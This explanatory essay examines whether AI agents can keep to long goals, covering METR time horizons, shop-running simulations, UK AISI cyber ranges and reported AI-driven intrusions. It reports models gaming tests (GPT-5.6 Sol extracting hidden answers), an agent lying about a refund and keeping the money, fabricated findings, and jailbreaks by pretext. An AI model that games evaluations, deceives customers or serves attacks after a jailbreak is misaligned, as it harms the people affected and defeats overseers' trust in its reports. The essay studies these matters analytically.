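A task counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The time horizon is therefore a reasonable test of whether an agent can keep to one goal.

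The horizon describes how much human labour a task would take, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. People often take a twelve-hour horizon to mean that an agent can work alone for twelve hours, but one of the original study's main authors rejected that reading in a January note (METR, 2026).

Horizons have grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Kwa and colleagues had estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. After moving to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) found that it doubled every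 196 days over the whole series, but every 89 days counting only from 2024.

These numbers are less certain than they look. METR (2026) reported in March that it had made a mistake in regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of older models less. A much larger uncertainty remained, as Lee points out, because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

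METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used for all these models. The set contains 228 tasks, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five would take a person 16 hours or more. A model that solves most of the hardest tasks could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, because there are too few long tasks to fit the curve accurately at that end.

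In June METR (2026) had another difficulty when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR endorsed none of these values. An agent that cheats is still pursuing a high score, so this is a poor example of an agent losing track of its goal. The cheating also makes the results a poor measure of how long the agent can keep working on the task people intended.

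The newest figure comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites The Information's account that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR added much longer tasks for this update, and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

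### Do agents have a half-life?

If an agent fails at a constant rate as it works through a task, its success should fall with length in the way that a radioactive material decays. Toby Ord proposed this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A long task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and a task that takes a person twice as long has roughly twice as many of them. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life, measured in human working time:

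success rate = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Under this model, the 80% horizon is always ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, so Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes. Ord's model also predicts too long an 80% horizon for two other AI models, whose results the LessWrong user tdo (2025) collected in *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR found 25. For o3, the prediction was 30 minutes and the result was 20.

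So these agents are less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies. With a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5 should have failed about 6 per cent of 27-minute tasks, but it failed about 20 per cent. On tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, however, a constant failure rate implies only 6 per cent success, while METR's curve gives about 31 per cent. That higher figure is mostly extrapolation, because few of METR's tasks are that long.

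One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because the early steps include understanding the problem and choosing an approach. In 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Hamilton's work that year also suggested a decline, and a steeper one for people than for AI models.

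But the same pattern can appear when no agent improves during any task. For example, an agent might find half of the tasks easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, while its failure rate stays constant within each task. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 111 minutes and its 80% horizon about 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.19, which is close to GPT-5's. Hard tasks would cause most of its failures at short task lengths, and most of its successes at longer lengths would be on easy tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

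In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that no curve of this kind can settle the matter, however precisely METR measures it, and proposes comparing repeated runs of the same task instead. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3, which means that runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together more than a constant rate allows.

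Zhao's own tests on METR's original set of tasks give evidence against a constant or falling failure rate for all five leading models examined. The tests rest on assumptions that the data cannot verify, and on the newer set the answer depends on how METR obtained the times humans take. The results could mean that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, or that the time a task takes a human is only a loose guide to how hard it is for an AI.

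The sceptic's argument depends on the first explanation. If the second is right, many failures happen because a task includes something the agent can't do, and it would fail those tasks even if it never lost track of its goal. METR reports that among tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model solved about a third every time, about a third never, and the rest only some of the time.

### Models misled by their own mistakes

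Sinha and colleagues measured errors at each step instead of inferring them from a curve. They gave the model a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The instructions supplied all the knowledge and planning the task required, so any error was a failure to keep carrying out a simple procedure.

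Models that made no mistakes at the start became less accurate as the turns went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at a later turn. Because a language model continues the text it is given, it was more likely to get a sum wrong when the history contained more wrong sums. The researchers called this effect self-conditioning.

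This contradicts the assumption behind the 37 per cent figure that the chance of error at each step is independent of earlier steps. An early mistake here makes later ones more likely, so a long task can go worse than the single-step accuracy suggests. Larger models completed more steps but were still affected.

Models that reason before they answer largely avoided self-conditioning. They did not become less accurate when the researchers filled the record with errors. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, while the next-best model, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. Since leading models now work this way, this simple form of self-conditioning explains the failures of 2024 better than those of 2026. It may survive in less obvious forms, such as when an agent treats a wrong assumption in its notes as settled and builds on it. The "Hot Mess" study of early 2026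 found that the longer models reasoned, the less coherent their errors became.

### Running a shop

Running a business is a harder test of persistence than adding numbers, because the agent has to work out for itself which step comes next. In February 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Each task is easy, but a run can last for more than 20 million tokens, far more than fit in the context window, so the agent has to rely on notes.

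The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried the simulation ended with $844. But every model had runs that collapsed. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived before it had, could not stock the machine and decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. When the daily fee kept leaving its account, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the context window filling up, so running out of memory does not seem to have been the main cause. The FBI episode seems instead to have happened because the agent never went back to check whether the order had arrived.

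In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with real money. They let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025, and the shop lost money. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claude agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It also spent part of 31 March and 1 April insisting that it was a person who would make deliveries in a blue blazer and a red tie.

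In those cases the model lost track of what it was doing, which newer models do less often. In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, run with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, in which the shop had largely stopped having weeks when it lost money. Better models were only part of the reason. Anthropic had also given the agent better records of its stock and customers, which left the model less to remember, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

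Andon Labs had meanwhile made its simulation harder. In Vending-Bench 2, which covers a full year, suppliers may overcharge or go out of business and customers may demand refunds. Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. These agents stay in business for a year, but they earn far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could make.

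Claude Opus 4.6 also kept to the goal in ways that nobody would want. Instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, it told one customer that a refund was on its way and then decided to keep the money.

An agent can also abandon its goal under pressure from people. In late 2025, journalists at The Wall Street Journal tested a version of the shopkeeper in their newsroom and talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5. This happened mainly because the agent was too willing to accept other people's claims about what its goal should be, rather than because it forgot the goal. A simulation with polite customers would not reveal this weakness.

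### Tidy tasks and real work

Critics of time horizons object mostly to the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to limits that METR's researchers had already listed. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgements, and few tasks punish a single mistake. No task involves other agents that might cooperate or compete. *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), from the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, praises the care that went into the tasks. But it objects to rating problems by how long they take a person, and models by the problems they solve half the time, a success rate too low for work such as accounting.

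METR concedes much of this. It says on its page that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. It also says the human times are like those of a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knows the project would often be faster.

Records from inside AI companies avoid the problem of tidy tasks because they come from work that somebody needed done. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's report on the announcement adds that people still had to step in during more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that the agents completed successfully.

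OpenAI published a second instalment, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those that would take four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing software that serves models to users. Some work that looked finished needed substantial correction.

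These figures fit Ord's model poorly. The model assumes a constant failure rate, so doubling a task's length should square the success rate. That would reduce 46 per cent to about 21 per cent, but the agents achieved 35 per cent. They struggled even with fairly short tasks, but their success rate fell less than expected as tasks got longer.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), uses the same records, along with similar ones from Google, to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI agents. He calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer. Those estimates convert a model's general capability score into a task length, and the conversion may account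 for part of the gap. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. These factors are unlikely to explain such a large gap, which supports the critics' view that agents are unreliable, although the rise from 13 to 35 per cent in seven months supports their opponents' view that agents are improving.

Retrying makes up for less of an agent's unreliability when runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent with GPT-5's pattern near its horizon always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and has an even chance on the rest, so that it completes half of its attempts overall. If attempts were independent, five attempts at one task would give it a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. With GPT-5's pattern the chance is about 66 per cent, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always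 fails. An attacker who must get into one particular network would therefore gain much less from retrying than if attempts were independent, but one who would settle for any of five unrelated networks, trying each once, would again have a 97 per cent chance.

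## Simulated network attacks at the UK AI Security Institute

Breaking into a company's computer network takes several skills, used in an order that depends on what the attacker finds along the way. An AI system that attacks a network therefore has to combine skills while keeping to one goal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before release, measures this ability on cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where people or AI agents can practise attacks.

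AISI also tests skills separately, with challenges in which a model has to find a weakness in one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, explains that even the hardest of these challenges test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. AISI built the ranges to test whether a model can carry out such a sequence of steps.

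### The Last Ones

One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The agent starts with access to one part of the network, and a full attack takes 32 steps. The agent has to find out what is on the network, exploit weaknesses, obtain other people's login details, figure out how unfamiliar software works, and move from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

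In the April results, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. Its other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, which is past the halfway point.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added two results. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The samples are small, and three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, so the improvement from three to six may be partly luck. If all 32 steps were equally hard and no mistake could be repaired, an agent would only need to get about 98 per cent of steps right instead of 96 to raise its success rate from 30 to 60 per cent.

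Mythos Preview was close to perfect on AISI's separate challenges. It solved the six longest, which would each take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. The same model failed on the range at least four times in ten, but this difference does not establish a composition gap. The challenges were not the steps of the range, and 98 per cent reliability at each step would be enough to explain the failures, even if combining the steps added no difficulty.

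Results from weaker models are just as hard to interpret. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a stall may mean that the model lacked the skill for the next step, or that it had the skill but couldn't sustain a long plan. These are different claims in the sceptic's argument, and we can't tell from the number of completed steps which one applies.

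Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has measured how well the same two models perform separate skills and whole attacks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on whole attacks rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Success rates on the separate skills rose much less, from 94 to 100 per cent for short network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The newer model may therefore be better at combining skills, though small improvements in the separate skills also add up over a long attack.

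Developers may not need to train models to attack networks in order to get these results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees cyberattack ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

### A larger budget for each attempt

AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. This total covers everything the model reads and writes, including earlier text it rereads at each step. AISI often allows only 2.5 million tokens for comparisons on its separate challenges.

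Agents spend much of an attack on approaches that fail. An agent with a small budget may run out of tokens before it can try something else, and its low score will then look like a lack of ability. In April, Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as its budget approached the 100-million-token limit.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked at five models on this range and found that three were still improving at the token limit. The other two, the oldest and the newest, had levelled off, meaning that their scores were rising by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to lack the ability to get further, however many tokens it could use. The newest, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

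More tokens therefore help a model that can already make some progress, but do not make up for missing skills. At least on this range, the result for Mythos Preview also weakens AISI's suggestion in May that recent models would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

Such long attempts exceed the context window, so the harness replaces older text with a summary that the model writes. A model that finishes the range has kept its plan through these summaries, which is evidence against the claim that AI systems can't keep to one goal over many steps.

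An attacker can buy a larger token budget without any extra expertise. AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and estimated it at $46 for GLM-5.2. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost only $1.19, but that model did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5.

### From the office network to the machinery

AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is closer to the missile illustration. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves or turbines. The agent also has to get through ordinary office systems in the range.

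Mythos Preview failed on this range in April. AISI reported that it got stuck in the ordinary computing sections. The failure therefore gave little information about whether the model could have handled the industrial equipment.

The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May, the first time any model had done so. AISI's announcement does not show where the other seven attempts failed, so they could have failed in either part. In the three successful attempts, one AI system got through a computer network and completed an attack on the simulated machinery beyond it, without a person linking the two steps. Among AISI's published tests, this is the closest equivalent to breaking a code and then using the result to control a weapon, although a missile launch system has safeguards that Cooling Tower does not simulate.

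Access to industrial controls is not much use to an attacker who doesn't understand the equipment. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) illustrates this with recent attacks by people. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system by changing the system's settings. A piece of malware aimed at Israeli water plants could spread, but the part meant to cause damage was unfinished. Knowledge of the physical process is a kind of context, and people have usually gained it through years of experience in an industry.

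In October 2026 the American consultancy Booz Allen described a test on real equipment. It had built an isolated imitation factory with industrial controllers, sensors and a robotic arm, and given AI models little more than the network's boundaries. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models met all eight objectives, including taking control of the arm and moving it. In one test a model changed the wrong version of an operator's display, detected that nothing had happened, and identified the version it needed.

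The models had to wait for a person's approval before any physical action, so the test doesn't show that a model can complete an attack with physical effects on its own. The account also comes from Booz Allen itself. But it suggests that models can learn a good deal about unfamiliar equipment while they work, which would reduce the advantage of industry experience.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

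An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and no attempt affects the others, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The newer checkpoint succeeded in 60 per cent of its attempts on The Last Ones. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be about 94 per cent.

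AISI's 30 per cent success rate comes from only ten attempts, so the true rate could be much lower. If it were 7 per cent, ten attempts would produce at least one success only about half the time.

All ten attempts also targeted the same network. Retrying doesn't help against a network that the model always fails to break into, so the 97 per cent figure may not apply to targets other than The Last Ones.

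The calculation also assumes that the attacker can keep trying after a failure. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the owner, who could then shut the attacker out for good. The table gives the chance of success within ten attempts for different made-up chances that a failure ends the attack, again assuming that each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the attack (%) | Chance of success within ten attempts (%) |
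|---|---|
| 0 | 97 |
| 10 | 80 |
| 20 | 68 |
| 50 | 46 |
| 100 | 30 |

Even a modest chance of detection removes much of the benefit of retrying. If defenders catch half of all failures, an attacker allowed ten attempts is less likely to succeed than one allowed two attempts with no risk of detection, who would succeed 51 per cent of the time.

Ten full attempts also cost ten times as much as one. McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed budget on one long attempt with dividing it among ten short ones, though not on cybersecurity tasks. On difficult exam questions, dividing the budget raised the success rate from about 42 to 61 per cent. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of longer programming tasks, the rate rose only from about 67 to 70 per cent, because each attempt needed a large budget to make progress. A network attack is more like the programming tasks, so an attacker who divided the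 budget for one full attempt among ten would probably not get ten useful attempts.

### A network with no planted route

Like the laboratory tests of combined skills, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were designed to be solvable. AISI placed weaknesses in both networks that led from the start to the goal. A model had to find them, but it didn't have to deal with the possibility that no route existed.

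AISI removed this help in a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December 2026. AISI spent five months building the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on computer security, helped review the design. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

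Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate of about 74 per cent could still succeed in 12 out of 12 attempts, but the Astra models would seldom need a second attempt on this network.

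The agents received only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Their work drew on cryptography and detailed knowledge of operating systems. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

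This is stronger evidence against the claim about combining skills than either of the earlier ranges. Nobody had told the agents which skills belonged together or left clues connecting them. The agents had to discover that what they learned in one place would be useful in another, and the system in the missile illustration would have to make the same kind of connection. However, the agents did know from their goal what to look for.

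The typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

A mistake in the set-up made the test easier than AISI had intended by letting the agents reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. AISI had also turned off one of the usual Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both organisations describe their targets as hardened but evidently mean different sets of defences, and the results can't be assumed to apply to every well-protected network.

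### Missing defenders and assigned goals

None of AISI's three ranges had people defending it. The Last Ones also had no defensive software, and agents weren't penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had software that automatically protected its machines, but no team, human or AI, that could notice an attack and respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

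Models also seem to be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at other skills. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at evasion 52 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, although Astra was much better at whole attacks. A network with alert defenders would therefore test the skill in which the newest models have improved least.

Many real networks, however, don't have alert defenders. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks on their own. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But Zero Energy was small, had no real users and did not use the online services most companies rely on, and these differences could make an attack on a real network either easier or harder.

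The scores could be too low or too high. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the Zero Energy results are "a floor, not a ceiling", and a better harness or a human guide might improve them. But AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with attacks. In July 2026, AISI also reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill the tests were meant to measure.

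In every range, AISI directed the models to attack, gave them access to the network and defined success. Models have also taken actions that nobody requested during these tests. The completion rates, however, measure only how well the models pursued the goal they were given, not whether they would choose to attack for reasons of their own.

The ranges also leave out most of the context a person would use to decide whether to attack at all. A simulated company has no patients who need its records or customers who lose their heating when its machinery stops, and the agent has permission to do anything inside it. An agent needs to understand the computers in detail to succeed, but it can get a perfect score without understanding whom the same attack would harm at a real company.

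## Attacks in which people chose the goal and AI linked the steps

Real networks have no route planted for the attacker, and someone may be monitoring them. Since 2025, security teams have described several groups that used AI agents against such networks. In each case, people chose the goal but left much of the planning to the agents or to software that directed the agents' next steps.

### GTG-1002

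Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected them in mid-September 2025 and confirmed that a few had succeeded.

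The group had built a framework around Claude Code, the programming agent that the weapons developers in Yemen also used. The framework connected copies of Claude to ordinary hacking tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and gave each copy a small technical job. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the attackers told Claude it worked for a security firm and was helping to test defences.

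An intrusion ran roughly like this:

1. A person entered a target. Claude listed the target's systems and looked for weaknesses.
2. Claude wrote an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a weakness, and checked that it would work. A person reviewed the findings and approved the attack.
3. Claude broke in, collected login details and worked out which systems each of them opened. A person authorised their use to move further into the network.
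4. Claude searched the databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence. A person made the final decision about what to steal.
5. Claude wrote up the attack, so that other people or later sessions could continue it.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

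At that rate, supervision takes little human time. If all 30 targets had needed six decisions each, and every decision had taken 20 minutes, people would have spent 60 hours supervising the whole operation, not counting the time to build the framework and check Claude's results. But the share of work is a poor guide to who was in control, because approving an exploit took only a few minutes and the attack would have stopped without that approval.

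Whether Claude or the group's software joined the stages together matters more to the sceptic's argument, and Anthropic describes this in two ways. In one passage, Claude breaks a complicated attack into tasks and hands them to other copies of itself. In another, the software keeps the record of the attack, moves it from one phase to the next and combines the results. Both probably did some of the joining. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a model can link the steps within a phase, such as finding a password and working out what it opens, but weaker evidence that Claude could have run the whole operation without that software.

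Claude also made things up. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers doubted the report itself. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered the dispute over the 90% figure. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some critics called the report "made up" and others thought it overstated the incident. CyberScoop quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who objected that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things" and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses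 of the attacking computers, that help others recognise the same attacker. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that other organisations can't tell whether they were victims too without these indicators.

So the figure of 80 to 90 per cent rests on Anthropic's word. The company sells Claude and recommends AI for defence in the same report, which gives it some interest in making the attack look impressive. It also had to correct its announcement the day after publication. Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second, not thousands per second as Anthropic first claimed.

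Beaumont's complaint that the techniques were ordinary is a weaker objection to the claim that AI can link separate skills toward a goal. Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and that the group's own programming went into connecting them. If every separate skill was old, anything new about the campaign must have been how the skills were joined and how little human time that took.

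### An agent that changed its plan

A campaign from 2026 is much better documented, because the AI agent accidentally exposed its own logs. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a hacker using the Chinese model DeepSeek in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. When the hacker sent a command over Telegram, a messaging app, the agent started a file server in the wrong place. This put the hacker's whole working directory on the open internet, including target lists, access keys and the agent's session logs.

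One of those logs, from 7 May 2026, records an entire attack. The operator had already given the agent a tool to search for internet-connected systems and a procedure for jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety training. Unit 42 recovered an initial task but no further instructions from the operator.

The agent started with a known weakness in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit, found 84 systems running Langflow and identified one with a vulnerable version. The exploit failed because it needed either an automatic login or a public identifier, and the system had neither. The agent noted that so few systems used Langflow that there was probably nothing to gain, and told itself to "Search for larger-scale vulns".

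The agent then counted how many systems used each of ten kinds of product, looked through recent public exploits, and chose n8n, a program that automates office tasks. Its search returned 25,209 systems in China. The agent sampled about 100, probed about 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. It reread the exploit code only after this, and noticed that the attack required an upload form that anyone could use without logging in. One of the three systems had forms, but they all required a login. The agent scanned more than 50 other systems, found no open form, and did not break into any system.

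The agent gave up on Langflow and tried n8n without being told to do either. A system that only executes a specific task and stops could not have changed its plan like this while pursuing the same goal. The agent's judgement was less impressive, since it chose n8n because the weakness had the highest severity rating and the exploit was popular. It didn't first check what the exploit needed, even though its attempt on Langflow had just failed because of a missing requirement.

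Unit 42 concludes that the margin of failure was narrow because systems with weaker settings would have been vulnerable, though this is true of most failed break-ins. The same hacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that Unit 42 also gave a total of only three successful attacks, without reconciling the numbers. By either count, all confirmed successes came from manual work.

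Agents can keep attacking for longer than this one did. Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, reports on a jailbroken DeepSeek agent that, according to Malbear Labs, spent two weeks attacking a single company. But an agent can stay active without making progress, as the vending machine simulations showed.

### From old keys to an internal network

Agents have had more success when people gave them a starting point. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes two campaigns in which people picked the targets and set the goals, while a language model decided which commands to run.

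The security company CrowdStrike investigated the larger attack. A group that it links to China and calls Vapor Panda used a framework named ARTEX, running mostly on DeepSeek, to attack more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October 2026. A main agent assigned work to planning agents and worker agents, which recorded their findings in a shared graph. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got inside nine of the organisations, fewer than one in twenty, although other intrusions may have escaped notice.

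The attack on a Greek government body comes closer to the missile illustration than anything in the other campaigns. The operator gave the agent a file from 2022 that contained authentication keys for the organisation's mail server. Apparently nobody had changed the keys since. The agent used them to forge an administrator's pass and read people's mail. In one user's sent mail, it found settings for the organisation's private network connection. It combined these with another leaked key from the operator to reach the internal network.

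Each result in these attacks was useful only because it made the next step possible. Either the operator or the agent had to recognise that an email attachment could lead to a network. It may have been the operator, since the recovered transcripts show a person giving written instructions at decision points. That person also supplied both keys, but the agent did the forging, reading and connecting, and tried another route when one failed. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the total that AISI allows for an attempt at The Last Ones.

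Kaspersky, another security company, described a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and waited two weeks before installing a program that received commands from a model on their own server. Within two minutes, the program had set itself up to survive a restart and had examined the machine. It spent about five hours mapping the rest of the network. A few days later, it moved between machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour. The attackers controlled the main administrator accounts three to four days after installing the program.

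The program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only ran the commands it received. The model planned the steps but had no direct presence on the network. Anyone who examined either part alone might conclude that it could not carry out an attack.

### Was exploit_agent fully autonomous?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a system called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on an exposed server. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system acted when the maker of a popular web application published a patch, an update that repairs a weakness. It compared the code before and after the patch to work out what the weakness had been, then drafted an exploit and ran it.

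The system had to read code, infer a weakness from a patch and write a working attack. This combination of skills is effective because many organisations take days or weeks to install a patch. However, whoever built the system seems to have chosen the order of the steps. The models had to solve each stage but did not have to discover that a patch could lead to a break-in.

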